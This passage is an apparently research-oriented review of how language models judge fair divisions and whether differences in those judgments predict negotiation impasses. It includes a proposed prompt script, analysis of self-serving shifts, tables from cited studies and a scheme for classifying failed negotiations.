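If a phrase in the question raises every answer by five points, it also raises their average by five points, however many answers are sampled. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* (2025) therefore recommends checking consistency across repeated runs and across paraphrases separately. It also warns against relying on a temperature of zero, which makes a model choose its most likely next word each time. This suppresses random variation between runs, but the answer may still depend on the phrasing.

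The fairness gap can be much noisier than the two judgments it comes from. When the claims become more unequal, both models will probably give the larger claimant more. Subtraction removes this shared movement but leaves the noise in both answers. For two judgments that vary equally and have independent noise,

reliability of the gap = (r − c) / (1 − c)

where r is the reliability of each judgment and c is the correlation between the two models' judgments across cases. If r is 0.9 and c is 0.8, the reliability of the gap is only 0.5, and a true correlation of 0.50 would appear as about 0.35. The more alike the two models are, the more samples a researcher needs to measure the difference between them.

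A reliable measure can still fail to predict behaviour. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found correlations of at least 0.965 between separate runs of its questionnaire, yet the models' self-descriptions did not match how they behaved. *Plausible but Not Valid* (2026) reports that survey respondents simulated by GPT-5.4 were more consistent on retesting than people were (0.93 against 0.78), but, as its title indicates, it does not consider the simulated respondents valid.

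### A proposed script for the 2050-point case

The following script is a proposal, and nobody appears to have tested it. It measures neutral judgments.

1. Start a new conversation and describe the quiz, the claims of 1660 and 830 points, the reduced budget of 2050, and the payoff of zero if there is no deal. Call the two people A and B, and always mention A first.
2. Ask one of three questions:
   - "As a neutral arbitrator with no involvement, what division of the 2050 points would you consider fair?"
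   - "You have no connection to A or B. How many points should each receive for the division to be fair?"
   - "A person with nothing to gain wants to divide the 2050 points fairly. How many should go to A, and how many to B?"
3. Add: "Explain your reasoning, then give two exact whole numbers that add up to 2050, first for A and then for B."
4. Make A the better performer in half the conversations and B in the other half.
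5. Hold 20 conversations for each of the six combinations of question and labels, or 120 per model, with the settings that the model will use when it negotiates.
6. Convert each answer to the larger claimant's share. Average the answers within each combination, then average the six results with equal weight.

All three questions use the word "fair" because people can find a division acceptable even when they think it is unfair. None gives a sample answer, since a model might copy it. The description should contain the same facts that the negotiators will receive. The Vienna survey, for example, included the statement that the division of the budget had always depended on performance, which may have encouraged proportional answers. Adding that statement to only one of the two descriptions would change the facts of the case as well as the wording.

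Swapping the labels balances any tendency to favour the name A or the person mentioned first. It can't separate the two tendencies, but a forecast doesn't require that. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) similarly presents each pair of situations in both orders. When a question offers a list of options, researchers can combine the answers to its paraphrases by majority vote, as *Can LLMs Imagine Moral Alternatives Beyond Binary Dilemmas?* did. When the answers are amounts, they can average them.

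The next table shows how the rule would work for one model, using invented figures for the larger claimant's share.

| | Larger claimant is A | Larger claimant is B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| First question | 67% | 65% | 66% |
| Second question | 66% | 62% | 64% |
| Third question | 60% | 58% | 59% |

The model's neutral judgment is 63%. If this model represents the larger claimant and the other side's model answers 50% to every question, the gap is 13 points overall and 16, 14 and 9 points on the separate questions. The gap is positive each time, so the forecast does not depend on which question is used. If the other model answers 62% to every question, the gap is only 1 point overall and 4, 2 and −3 points on the separate questions. When the sign changes like this, the researcher should record that there is no clear gap.

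The researcher should discard answers whose amounts don't add up to 2050, repeat those conversations, and report how many there were. The researcher could also run a separate batch of conversations in which the model may answer that no single division is fairest. The proportion of such answers would indicate how firm the model's view is, but the answers themselves should be left out of the average.

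To estimate reliability, the researcher can split each set of 20 conversations into two halves, calculate every gap once from each half, and correlate the results across pairs of models and cases. More conversations will help if the halves differ. If the halves match but the three questions give different gaps, the researcher will have to find out which words cause the difference, because more conversations won't remove it.

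## Does a model's judgment shift once it has a side?

Under the script for the 2050-point case, each model gives an outsider's view of what is fair, then later bargains for one of the claimants. Suppose a model calls 67% fair for the larger claimant as an outsider, but 73% once it represents that claimant. A forecast that uses the first figure will understate the conflict. The difference of 6 percentage points is the model's self-serving shift, which is how far its judgment moves in its own side's favour when it learns which side it has. The shift is negative if taking a side makes the model more generous to the other party.

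Models often answer differently as participants than as outsiders. But the direction of the shift varies between studies, between models and sometimes between versions of the same question, so a researcher can't correct a neutral judgment by adding a standard amount.

### How the shifts add up

Let n₁ and n₂ be the shares that the two models, as outsiders, consider fair for the first party. The neutral gap is n₁ − n₂. Once the models know their sides, the first party's model raises its figure by its shift s₁, to n₁ + s₁. The second party's model also moves towards its own side, which means lowering the first party's share, to n₂ − s₂. Subtracting the second figure from the first gives

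own-side gap = (n₁ − n₂) + s₁ + s₂

The two shifts add up because they move the figures in opposite directions. If each model's figure moves 6 points towards its own side, the gap between them grows by 12 points. A change of wording that raises both figures by 6 points doesn't affect the gap.

The next table applies the formula to the salary case. As outsiders, one model considers 67% fair for the larger claimant and the other considers 50% fair. Each model has a shift of 6 points.

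| Larger claimant's model | Smaller claimant's model | Neutral gap | Own-side gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 67% model | Another copy of it | 0 | 12 |
| 67% model | 50% model | 17 | 29 |
| 50% model | 67% model | −17 | −5 |

In the first row, the copy that represents the larger claimant considers 73% fair for that claimant, and the other copy considers 61% fair. So they demand 73% and 39% for their own sides, which is 112% of the budget, even though they gave identical answers as outsiders. If each copy will accept up to 5 points less than what it considers its fair share, no split is acceptable to both.

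The other two rows show that swapping roles reverses the sign of the neutral gap but not of the shifts. The two own-side gaps are 29 and −5. Their average, 12, is the sum of the shifts, and half their difference, 17, is the neutral gap. A researcher who has only own-side judgments can therefore recover both the neutral gap and the sum of the shifts, provided that each model shifts equally far whichever claimant it represents. That may not be true, because the larger claimant can appeal to a better quiz score while the smaller one has to appeal to equality, and a model might adopt one of these arguments more readily than the other.

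If the shifts were 9 points each, the own-side gap in the last row would be +1. When the two shifts add up to more than the difference in principle, the demands exceed the budget in both arrangements, so swapping sides no longer removes the conflict.

Shifts of 6 points would probably not cause an impasse between parties with an ordinary human concern for fairness. Under Birkeland and Tungodden's formula with β = 8, a pair with the 29-point gap can still agree to give the larger claimant anything from 48.4% to 64.9%, compared with 43.6% to 69.5% without the shifts.

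### Dividing items as one of the recipients

In two of their problems, Hosseini and Khanna had each model divide items among three people, first as an outsider, then as the second person, and then as the third. The table shows the benefit each of those two people received under the model's most common answer, first when the model was an outsider and then when it was that person.

| | Problem 2, second person | Problem 2, third person | Problem 6, second person | Problem 6, third person |
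|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48 → 48 | 43 → 52 | 60 → 20 | 52 → 54 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 48 → 48 | 43 → 23 | 60 → 40 | 52 → 54 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 93 → 48 | 20 → 25 | 40 → 40 | 52 → 97 |
| Llama 3 70B | 93 → 93 | 20 → 20 | 20 → 20 | 97 → 97 |

(The participant version of problem 6 used slightly different item values, which explains the rises from 52 to 54.)

As the third person in problem 6, Gemini nearly doubled its benefit by taking an item it had usually given to the second person. As the second person in problem 2, it gave up almost half of what it would have awarded someone else. GPT-4o gained 9 points in one case and lost 40 in another. Llama's most common answer gave the same benefit in all four cases. These results don't support a single shift for each model, let alone one for all models.

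Three of the four sacrifices helped nobody. Claude twice and Gemini once left an item unallocated that, as outsiders, they would have given to the same person. GPT-4o's loss of 40 points did help someone else, raising the third person's benefit from 52 to 97. In the salary case the two amounts must add up to 2050, so a model can't take less without giving the other claimant more. Models that discard an item to look modest might behave differently when taking less benefits an opponent.

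People's answers as outsiders did not differ significantly from their answers as the second person. In problem 6, 28.1% chose the division that gave the second person 60 when they were outsiders, and 34.1% chose it when they were the second person.

The models' answers varied more between runs than the table suggests. GPT-4o's most common answer as the second person in problem 2 appeared in only 20% of runs, so a small change in its tendencies could have made a different answer the most common.

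### Playing for money and advising a player

In *What Do LLMs Want?*, a Federal Reserve working paper, Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues (2026) had models divide money in a version of the dictator game. Player A chooses what fraction of a pot to offer Player B. If B refuses, A keeps the whole pot, so A risks nothing by offering zero.

The researchers described the game in three ways. In one prompt, they told the model that it was Player A. In another, they presented the pot as money to divide between the model and the user. In the third, they asked the model to help Player A decide and reminded it that A's objective was to get as many points as possible. The table shows what the paper's regressions imply the model would offer the other player when it was not asked for reasons.

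| | Advising Player A | Playing as Player A | Dividing with the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 1% | 44% | 16% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 6% | 51% | 29% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 1% | 45% | 46% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2% | 2% | 20% |
| Phi 4 | 52% | 45% | 54% |
| Gemma 3 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Llama 4 Scout advised Player A to keep almost everything, but offered nearly half when it was Player A. The adviser was not a neutral judge, because the prompt had told it what Player A wanted. The apparently large negative shift between the columns therefore combines the effect of taking a role with the effect of an instruction to maximise, and the experiment can't separate them.

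The adviser's position still matters for forecasting because a model negotiating for a client is more like an adviser than a player. A model told that it *is* the larger claimant may give an accommodating own-side judgment, then bargain hard when it *represents* that claimant. One possible reason is that training rewards models for appearing both fair and helpful, and taking most of the money looks greedy if the model keeps it but helpful if the money goes to a client.

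Even the two prompts that made the model a player produced different offers. Mistral Small 3.1 offered 44% as Player A but 16% when the other player was the user, while Llama 4 Maverick's offer rose from 2% to 20%. The wording that assigns a side can therefore affect the offer as much as having a side does.

Of the comparisons in this section, this experiment comes closest to dividing a fixed sum, but it measured offers rather than fairness judgments. Phi 4's explanation for one offer was that people commonly accept 40–50%. That would be a good reason in the ultimatum game, but in this game Player A loses nothing if B refuses. Neither player had earned a claim to the pot, so the models did not have to choose between an equal split and a proportional one. When Cook and colleagues turned the game into a landlord's decision about how much to reduce a tenant's rent, OLMo 2's and Phi 4's offers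 fell from around half to between 6% and 22%.

### Taking a side over blame

Models show a more consistent shift when they judge who is at fault. *Synthetic Socratic Debates* (Liu, Song and colleagues, 2025) used 131 disputes that people had described on Reddit, most often with friends, relatives or partners. Models rated who was more to blame on a scale from 1 (the narrator) to 5 (the other people involved). The researchers chose disputes that had divided human raters, whose average rating was 3. In a follow-up test, two of the models rated the disputes first as outsiders, then imagining themselves as the narrator, and then as the narrator's opponent.

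| | As an outsider | As the narrator | As the opponent | Gap between the two sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 3.30 | 1.82 | 1.48 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 2.71 | 3.83 | 2.28 | 1.55 |

Both models shifted blame away from whichever side they were given. GPT-4o's rating moved by 0.58 as the narrator and by 0.90 as the opponent, which adds up to the gap of 1.48 on a scale from 1 to 5. Two copies of GPT-4o that agree as outsiders would therefore end up more than a third of the scale apart if given opposite sides.

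Part of this may come from the way the question was asked. Reversing the order of the two actions moved Llama 4 Maverick's outsider rating from 2.71 to 3.05, almost as much as the 0.43 shift when it answered as the opponent. Telling a model to imagine being someone also encourages it to act out that person's probable opinion. In addition, a model loses nothing by blaming the other side, whereas a negotiator that claims more than the other side will concede risks losing the deal. These ratings suggest that taking a side can make two copies of a model disagree, but 1.48 points of blame can't be converted into a percentage of a salary budget.

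*ABHBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared models' choices as actors and as observers in dilemmas based on the video game *Detroit: Become Human*. In one dilemma, an android helping the police can obtain information that may save human lives, but only by shooting another android. The first-person prompt told the model that it was the android and had to choose. The third-person prompt described the same situation and asked which option the model preferred. Seven models answered five versions of the dilemma, some with images or dialogue from the game.

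Of the 35 comparisons between the android's perspective and an observer's, 13 showed a significant difference after correction for the number of tests. Models chose shooting more often as observers in five of these and less often in eight. In the text-only version, Gemma 3 27B chose it in 38.1% of runs as the android and 91.5% as an observer, while o3 chose it in 87.3% as the android and 50.0% as an observer. GPT-4.1 almost never chose it from either perspective.

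The direction of the shift could reverse within a single model. With text alone, GLM-4.5V chose to shoot in 77.1% of runs as the android and 24.6% as an observer. With dialogue added, it chose to shoot in 27.1% as the android and 94.1% as an observer. Li and colleagues conclude that third-person results cannot substitute for first-person behaviour. Similarly, a model's shift estimated in one dispute may not hold in another.

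This dilemma is very different from dividing money because it offers two options instead of a range of amounts, and nobody has to agree to the model's choice. Neither option clearly favours the android that makes the decision, so a change in the model's answer when it takes the android's perspective can't count as self-serving. The prompts also differed in more than perspective, since the model had to act in one and state a preference in the other.

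A story's point of view can change a model's judgment even when the model has no side in the dispute. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) rewrote 2,939 Reddit disputes for *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* and had four models judge who was at fault. Retelling a dispute from a different point of view, without the forum's usual language, changed 24.3% of verdicts. Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing an irrelevant detail, changed 7.5%. When the models judged the same unedited dispute again, their verdicts changed in 4% to 13% of cases.

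When van Nuenen and Sachdeva added a sentence in which the narrator denied doing anything wrong, models often blamed the narrator more, so the models were not simply siding with whoever told the story. The models had no side of their own in these cases, so the results concern the effect of wording more than self-serving shifts.

They also found that verdicts changed most in disputes where the model's answers already varied from run to run. If the same holds for disputes over money, the spread of a model's neutral judgments could help predict how far its judgment will move once it has a side. For example, a model that alternates between 50% and 67% when neutral could settle on whichever figure favours its client, while one that always answers 67% may stay there.

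### A changed judgment or a tougher demand

A model that demands more than it judged fair as an outsider may not have changed its view of what is fair. Suppose two models, as outsiders, judge 67% to be a fair share for the larger claimant, and both open at 75% when they represent that claimant. Just before bargaining, when each model knows its side, a researcher privately asks it what would be fair.

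| | Neutral judgment | Own-side judgment | Opening demand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 67% | 75% | 75% |
| Second model | 67% | 67% | 75% |

The first model's judgment shifted by 8 points. The second model's judgment did not shift, but it demands 8 points more than it considers fair, perhaps to leave room for concessions. The two models make identical opening offers, so the difference shows only in their answers to the private question.

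Dezső and Loewenstein (2019), in *Self-serving invocations of shared and asymmetric history in negotiations*, draw a similar distinction from earlier research on people. Some negotiators knowingly claim more than is fair and will reduce the claim to get a deal. Others have convinced themselves that their one-sided figure is objectively fair, and refuse to compromise. If models follow the same pattern, a model that believes its one-sided claim is fair is more likely to deadlock than one that knowingly overclaims. Under the theory, the model that knowingly overclaims will accept a larger drop from its opening demand, even if both models have the same tolerance below the share they consider fair.

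Researchers also compare a model's stated values, which it endorses when asked directly, with its revealed values, which its choices imply. A mismatch between the two is not evidence of a self-serving shift, because a model may state one principle and follow another even in a dispute where it has no side. Mahajan and colleagues found that telling models to follow their own stated rankings did not reliably make their choices match those rankings.

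A model may also fail to act on a principle because it can't work out what the principle requires, though this is less likely with the simple arithmetic of the salary case. Or it may apply its standard of fairness only when the request mentions fairness. When Hosseini and Khanna asked for "the most desirable" allocation, or just for an allocation, every model mostly maximised the total. A typical instruction to a negotiator doesn't mention fairness either, so this result is a reason to doubt that a model's answer to a fairness question will guide its offers. It doesn't show what would guide them instead in the salary case, because every division of a fixed sum has the same total.

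### Negotiators and uninvolved judges

Dezső and Loewenstein compared the two kinds of judgment in people and connected them to impasse. Their subjects first labelled images, and a coin toss decided whether they received a fixed payment for the work. In the shared-history condition, one toss per pair decided which of the two got paid, so one person won at the other's expense. In the independent-history condition, each person had a separate toss. Some of these pairs also had a winner and a loser, but neither had caused the other's result.

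Each pair answered a knowledge quiz, pooled their earnings and bargained over the pool. Beforehand, both wrote down what share would be fair for them, and they could earn a reward by matching the views of impartial judges from an earlier survey. They disagreed over whether the loser deserved compensation for losing the coin toss. Winner-loser pairs failed to settle more often when they had a shared history.

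The judges thought that losers deserved compensation, and more after a shared history than after independent ones. After a shared history, winners and losers both named a smaller share for the loser than the judges did, though losers came closer to the judges' figure. After independent histories, winners agreed with the judges and losers asked for more.

Since both sides faced the same panel of judges, the neutral gap in the decomposition is zero and the whole gap comes from the shifts. After a shared history, the winners had a positive shift and the losers a smaller negative one, meaning they asked for less than outsiders would have given them. After independent histories, only the losers shifted. So a self-serving gap can arise when only one party is self-serving, and which party judges more one-sidedly can change between two versions of the same dispute.

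Dezső and Loewenstein had to compare negotiators with different people who acted as judges, so they could measure only average shifts. A researcher can ask the same language model the neutral question and both own-side questions in separate conversations to estimate that model's shift on each side.

### Which judgment should the forecast use?

A neutral judgment is better for testing whether differences of principle cause impasses. If pairs with large neutral gaps deadlock more often, the explanation can't be that the models merely repeated an opening demand when asked about fairness, because neither had a side when it answered. But the neutral gap leaves out how each model's judgment shifts once it has a side, so it can't predict a deadlock between two copies of one model.

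The human evidence favours own-side judgments as predictors, both in Vienna and in the lawsuit studied by Babcock and colleagues. But an own-side answer may be partly advocacy. If the prompt tells a model to win as much as possible for its client and then asks what is fair, the answer may be little more than a first offer. Such answers could forecast impasses well, but they would mainly show that negotiators often fail to agree when their combined demands exceed the total.

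The form of the Vienna question reduces this problem. A researcher can tell the model which claimant it will represent, ask what a neutral arbitrator would consider fair, and add that the other side will not see the answer. Because Cook and colleagues' results varied so much between prompts, the prompt should assign the side in the same words as the later negotiation. It should not tell the model to maximise the client's share, but a separate batch of conversations could include that instruction to measure how much it changes the answer.

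Collecting both kinds of judgment takes only 360 conversations per model: 120 as an outsider, 120 for the larger claimant and 120 for the smaller claimant, as in the script. With ten models, the 20 own-side judgments are enough to calculate a gap for each of the 100 pairings, including each model against itself, before any negotiation.

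## How often do language models fail to agree, and what else explains it?

Researchers can test whether fairness gaps predict impasses only if some pairs of models fail to agree. Published failure rates for language models range from zero to almost 100%, and the set-up of the negotiation explains much of that range. Researchers who have looked closely at individual failures have mostly found causes other than a dispute over fairness.

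### Failure rates from zero to almost 100%

Recent studies have used very different games. Yadav, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of Theory of Mind and Prosocial Beliefs on Steering Human-Aligned Behaviors*, used an ultimatum game in which the proposer could make up to five offers. Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *PieArena*, took cases from an MBA course, such as a job offer and a licensing deal, and gave models six rounds to agree. Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026), in *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, had a buyer and a seller negotiate ten terms of a car purchase. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* (2026) covers agents that communicate across organisations, and *Diversity Without Fidelity* (2026) covers simulations in which an authority makes the decision if the agents can't agree.

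| Study | Who negotiated | Negotiations | Ended without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yadav and colleagues | Six models, each against itself | 300 per pairing of instructions | 0% with two "fair" players, 6.3% with two "greedy" ones |
| Zhu and colleagues | 13 models against each other | 432 per model | 3.5% to 21.1%, depending on the model |
| Cosentino and colleagues | Qwen3-235B against itself | 100 per condition | 5% to 22%, depending on the condition |
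| *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* | Three pairs of models | 241 in which a deal was possible | 42% in one condition |
| *Diversity Without Fidelity* | Four families of models | 495 | 22% in one condition, over 99% in the others |

In *Diversity Without Fidelity*, the same models faced the same three scenarios in every condition. They reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs in the "ledger" condition but in only 1 of 315 runs in the other conditions, where switching on the models' reasoning mode made no difference. The models' views of fairness seem unlikely to have changed that much between conditions. *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays* reports a smaller effect of the same kind. One pair of models failed to agree in 39 of 77 negotiations under one condition and 61 of 75 under another.

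The low rates in *PieArena* partly reflect how the models were selected. Zhu and colleagues started with 326 models and kept only those that could close a valid deal with a copy of themselves and walk away when no deal was worth making. Even among the 13 finalists, Grok 4.1 Fast failed in 3.5% of negotiations and GPT-5 in 3.9%, compared with 15.7% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 21.1% for ERNIE 4.5. These rates are averages over all of a model's opponents, so they don't show which pairings failed.

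Cosentino and colleagues set each side's payoff from no deal at the value of its worst possible contract. Practically any contract within both sides' limits would therefore have left both better off, so every failure counts as an impasse. They also ran two batches of 100 negotiations under the same condition, in which neither side knew the other's preferences. In one batch 13% failed, and in the other 5% did. A difference of several percentage points between two conditions of this size may therefore be due to chance.

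Models can also avoid failure by asking for little. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining*, groups of three traded coloured chips that each player valued differently. Each player proposed three trades, and the game continued after a refusal, so the study has no impasse rate. GPT-4o's proposals gave the other players a substantial share of the gain, and other copies of GPT-4o accepted them more often than people accepted each other's proposals. In the game with three kinds of chip, the language models achieved about 62% of the highest possible total gain, and people achieved 59%. Purpose-built statistical agents made greedier proposals and were often refused, but achieved up to 80%.

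If models make equally cautious offers when they divide a fixed sum, a positive fairness gap may never lead to incompatible demands. A model that considers 67% its fair share but asks for 55% can settle with one that considers 50% its fair share but asks for 45%. The chip experiment can't show whether this happens between different models, because each group contained only one type of player. It also used models from 2024, GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro.

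### Greedy, fair and selfless players

Yadav and colleagues came closer to varying the fairness gap itself. They told each player to be greedy, fair or selfless, which gives nine pairings. Six models from 2024 and early 2025 bargained over $10, and both players got nothing if the responder refused all five offers.

The researchers based their benchmarks on earlier studies of people. A greedy proposer should first propose to keep at least 70%, and a greedy responder should hold out for at least 60%. Those demands add up to 130%, yet 93.7% of games between two greedy players ended in a deal. Two fair players should each want 50%, and all 300 of their games ended in a deal, nearly always on the first offer. The other pairings needed more rounds. So incompatible instructions delayed agreement far more often than they prevented it.

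Players told to be greedy fell short of the benchmarks, so the real gap was smaller than 30 points, and this doesn't mean that the models would tolerate a shortfall of that size between them. Refusals can also be common even when most games end in agreement, because there are five rounds. A responder that refused each offer with a probability of 57% would still accept one of the five in about 94% of games.

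Agreement rates across the pairings don't follow the gap either. After two fair players, the highest rates were 95% for a greedy proposer with a selfless responder and 93.7% for two greedy players. Every pairing with a selfless proposer therefore agreed less often on average, even though a selfless proposer should keep no more than 30%, which leaves enough for a greedy responder. Some responders may have refused offers because they were too generous, since rejecting a favourable offer was one of the strategies they could choose. If models did this, a negative gap would not guarantee agreement, contrary to what the threshold theory implies.

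The experiment tests the effect of instructing a model to be greedy, but a model can follow that instruction without judging a greedy split to be fair. Each model also played only against itself, so the results don't measure the differences that models bring to a negotiation without such instructions.

### Does it help to negotiate with a copy?

If a shared view of fairness brings agreement, a model should do better with a copy of itself than with a different model. In *GLEE*, Shapira, Madmon and colleagues (2024) had models divide sums of money, haggle over prices or try to persuade a buyer. Their data now cover more than 80,000 games between 13 models released in 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. In all three kinds of game, giving both players the same model neither raised nor lowered efficiency, roughly the share of the possible gains that the players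 achieved.

Two copies of a model have a neutral gap of zero. If different models often disagreed on principle and this reduced what they achieved, mixed pairs should have done worse than pairs of copies, and they didn't. Fairness gaps could still matter, though, for several reasons.

When the models divided money, the sum usually shrank with each round of delay, and a failure to agree counted as zero. If the sum shrinks by 10% per round, a pair that always agrees in the third round has an efficiency of 81%, and so does a pair that agrees immediately in 81% of games and never agrees in the rest. Two pairs could therefore be equally efficient but have very different impasse rates. This objection is weaker for the price game, where delay carried no penalty and efficiency measured only whether the players traded when both would gain and didn't trade otherwise.

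Nobody in the money game had earned a larger share, so different models may have had similar views of a fair division, in which case the mixed pairs would have had small gaps too. Two copies of the same model can also have a positive own-side gap if each shifts towards the party it represents. Mixed pairs played in both arrangements, so half of any neutral gaps between them should have been negative, which would have diluted the harm done by the positive ones.

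Yao, Zou and Hawkins (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard*, used newer models and published a failure rate for each pair. Two agents share a supply of resources, such as wood and stone, and each has private projects that need particular amounts. They exchange up to five messages each and then submit their purchases separately. If their combined purchases exceed the supply of any resource, both get nothing for that round. The study covers 720 games of four rounds each. The table shows how often purchases exceeded the supply when the agents' goals conflicted strongly and when their goals were fully compatible.

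| Pair | Strong conflict | Compatible goals |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini with itself | 22.7% | 3.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 with itself | 30.0% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash with itself | 38.8% | 16.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini | 10.6% | 1.3% |
| GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash | 16.9% | 6.3% |
| Qwen 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.4% | 7.5% |

Under strong conflict, each pair of different models failed less often than either model did with a copy of itself, though the difference was tiny for the Qwen and Claude pair. Yao and colleagues suggest that different habits help agents coordinate when their goals conflict. For example, Claude accepted 44% of its partner's explicit proposals and GPT-5 mini accepted 21%, so one agent in that pair may have tended to lead and the other to follow.

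These failures aren't quite impasses, because agents can agree on a plan and then submit something else. The agents also didn't have to say what they considered fair. The results are evidence against the assumption that copies of a model will agree, but they don't show whether a measured gap between two models' fairness judgments would predict failure.

Newer models may also reach impasses less often. *Scaling Laws for Strategic Interactions*, which covers more than 30 models and 5,000 games, reports that more capable models produced more joint value and also took more of it from weaker opponents. A weaker model might accept a poor deal that it would have called unfair as an outsider, so two models with very different capabilities might reach a deal even when their fairness judgments differ widely.

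### Other reasons for failing

A model's first offer may matter more than its view of fairness. In *The Illusion of Rationality*, Ríos, Manrique and colleagues (2025) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro haggle over a price with copies of themselves, in 100 games each. The correlation between the opening price and the final price was 0.78 for Claude and 0.91 for Gemini. Ríos and colleagues attribute this to anchoring, the tendency of later figures to stay close to the first one.

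Part of the correlation between opening and final prices may come from how the researchers measured them. The players' private valuations varied from game to game, and the researchers converted each price to its position between the seller's valuation (0) and the buyer's (1). Suppose the seller always opens at 50 and the players always settle at 45. If the seller values the item at 20 and the buyer at 60, the two prices become 0.75 and 0.63. If the valuations are 40 and 80, they become 0.25 and 0.13. The converted prices rise and fall together even though the actual prices stay the same. Sellers in the experiment did often open at 50 whatever the item was worth to them, so this could have inflated the correlation.

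Anchoring could also prevent impasses, because an opponent that moves towards the first figure settles more easily. Failure becomes likely only if each side sticks to its own figure. Ríos and colleagues don't report how many games ended without a deal. In *GLEE*, when a person made the first offer to a model, the correlation between that offer and the person's final payoff was only 0.18, so models don't always follow an opening figure.

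Models may also fail to agree because they don't use what they know about the other side. Cosentino and colleagues gave some sellers a ranked list of the buyer's priorities. These sellers usually described the priorities correctly in their reasoning, but then gave the buyer what it wanted without demanding enough in return. They averaged 0.40, compared with 0.45 for sellers without the list, on a scale where 0 is the value of no deal and 1 is the best possible contract. Negotiations failed 22% of the time with the list and 13% without it, a difference that could be chance with 100 negotiations in each condition. The evidence that models fail to use information is therefore much stronger than the evidence that this causes deadlock. This failure should matter less in the 2050-point case, where both sides know the claims and have only one amount to settle.

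Misunderstanding is a stronger alternative explanation. Yao and colleagues had a language model label what went wrong in each round of their resource game. In 41.7% of the rounds in which purchases exceeded the supply, it found that an agent had abandoned an agreement. Some agents proposed a division, got the other side's consent and then made a new plan that ignored the conversation. Others switched when they noticed a more profitable option.

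In a follow-up with GPT-5 mini and Qwen 3.5 Flash, both agents could see all the projects from the start. Mistaken ideas about the other side's situation fell from 37.5% of rounds to 1.0%, but the rate of abandoned agreements hardly changed (14.8% to 13.8%), so better information evidently doesn't make an agent keep to a plan. An experiment on fairness can avoid much of the problem of abandoned agreements by making accepted offers binding.

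The same study found that agents sometimes split a resource equally without checking whether this suited their projects. Equal splits occurred in 12.5% of rounds, and about half of those rounds produced less than the best joint result. Unlike most of the other causes, this habit may lead to agreement where the fairness gap predicted a deadlock. For example, a model might call 67% fair as an outsider but propose 50% once it negotiates, because equal splits are easy to agree on.

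*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) reports that most deadlocks in its simulated consumer sales occurred because buyers kept asking for price cuts after the seller had stated its minimum. Weaker buyer models with low budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Instructing a model to get as much as possible for a client could encourage the same behaviour, but no published study appears to have compared the same pairs of models with and without such an instruction.

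Turn limits can make slow negotiations fail. In one condition of *Protocol Compression Changes Which Party Pays*, the pair labelled "nano-nano" ran out of turns in 106 of 119 negotiations, while the pair labelled "haiku-qwen" never did in 118. In *GLEE*'s price game, allowing ten rounds instead of one raised efficiency by 9 to 11 percentage points. Disagreement about fairness may still be why two models run out of turns, since the Vienna pairs with larger gaps took longer.

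Finally, a recorded failure may be a software error. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) describes 30 negotiations by Llama 3.1 8B, of which the scoring program counted 27 as successful. A manual check showed that two of the other three had also ended in agreement. In one, the agents agreed to split the units 60 to 40 but never used the required word "ACCEPT". In the other, the word was there but not on its own line. The third failed because the agents were confused, which the required format made worse, and not because they disagreed about fairness. The true success rate was therefore about 97% instead of 90%.

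Newer models make format errors too. In *PieArena*, only 68.3% of Claude Opus 4.5's outputs and 61.9% of Claude Sonnet 4.5's were valid, often because the model added an explanation after an otherwise correct answer. Some of these errors can't have prevented a deal, since no model's failure rate exceeded 21.1%. But when format errors are concentrated in one family of models, they can make the fairness gap seem to predict impasses. If a model that often breaks the format also gives unusual fairness judgments, its pairings will have large gaps and many recorded failures, even if the two are unrelated.

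### Sorting the failures

To explain why negotiations fail, a researcher can start by recording how each one ended. *TERMS-Bench* (2026) distinguishes acceptance by either side, rejection by the tested agent, a walk-away by its counterpart, and a timeout. It also separates cases in which no price would have suited both sides. But a rejection can have several causes, and the researcher has to read the transcript to tell them apart.

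The following scheme is a proposal. All four examples are invented, and they use the 2050-point case, with claims of 1660 and 830 points.

| Type of failure | How to recognise it | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal over fairness | A model prefers nothing to the share on offer and objects to the split itself | The smaller claimant's model turns down 683 points. It writes that both people did the same job and that it won't take less than half, even if this means getting nothing. |
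| Tactical holding out | A model would take the offer but waits for a better one | The smaller claimant's model turns down 683 points with one turn left. Its private notes call the offer acceptable but predict that the other side will add 50 points. The other side doesn't, and the turns run out. |
| Misunderstanding | The models have different ideas of what they agreed, or one forgets the agreement | Both models agree to "1367 points". Each takes this to be its own share, so the final claims total 2734. |
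| Technical failure | The models agree, but the software doesn't register it, or an error ends the conversation | Both models accept 1367 and 683. One adds a sentence of thanks after the word "accept", and the program records no deal. |

These explanations are easiest to check in reverse order. If the models clearly agreed on the same terms, the researcher should change the recorded outcome to a deal. If an outage or invalid output ended the conversation early, the researcher should run the negotiation again. Next, the researcher should compare what each model thought the terms were. The researcher then needs to decide between fairness and tactics only for the failures that remain.

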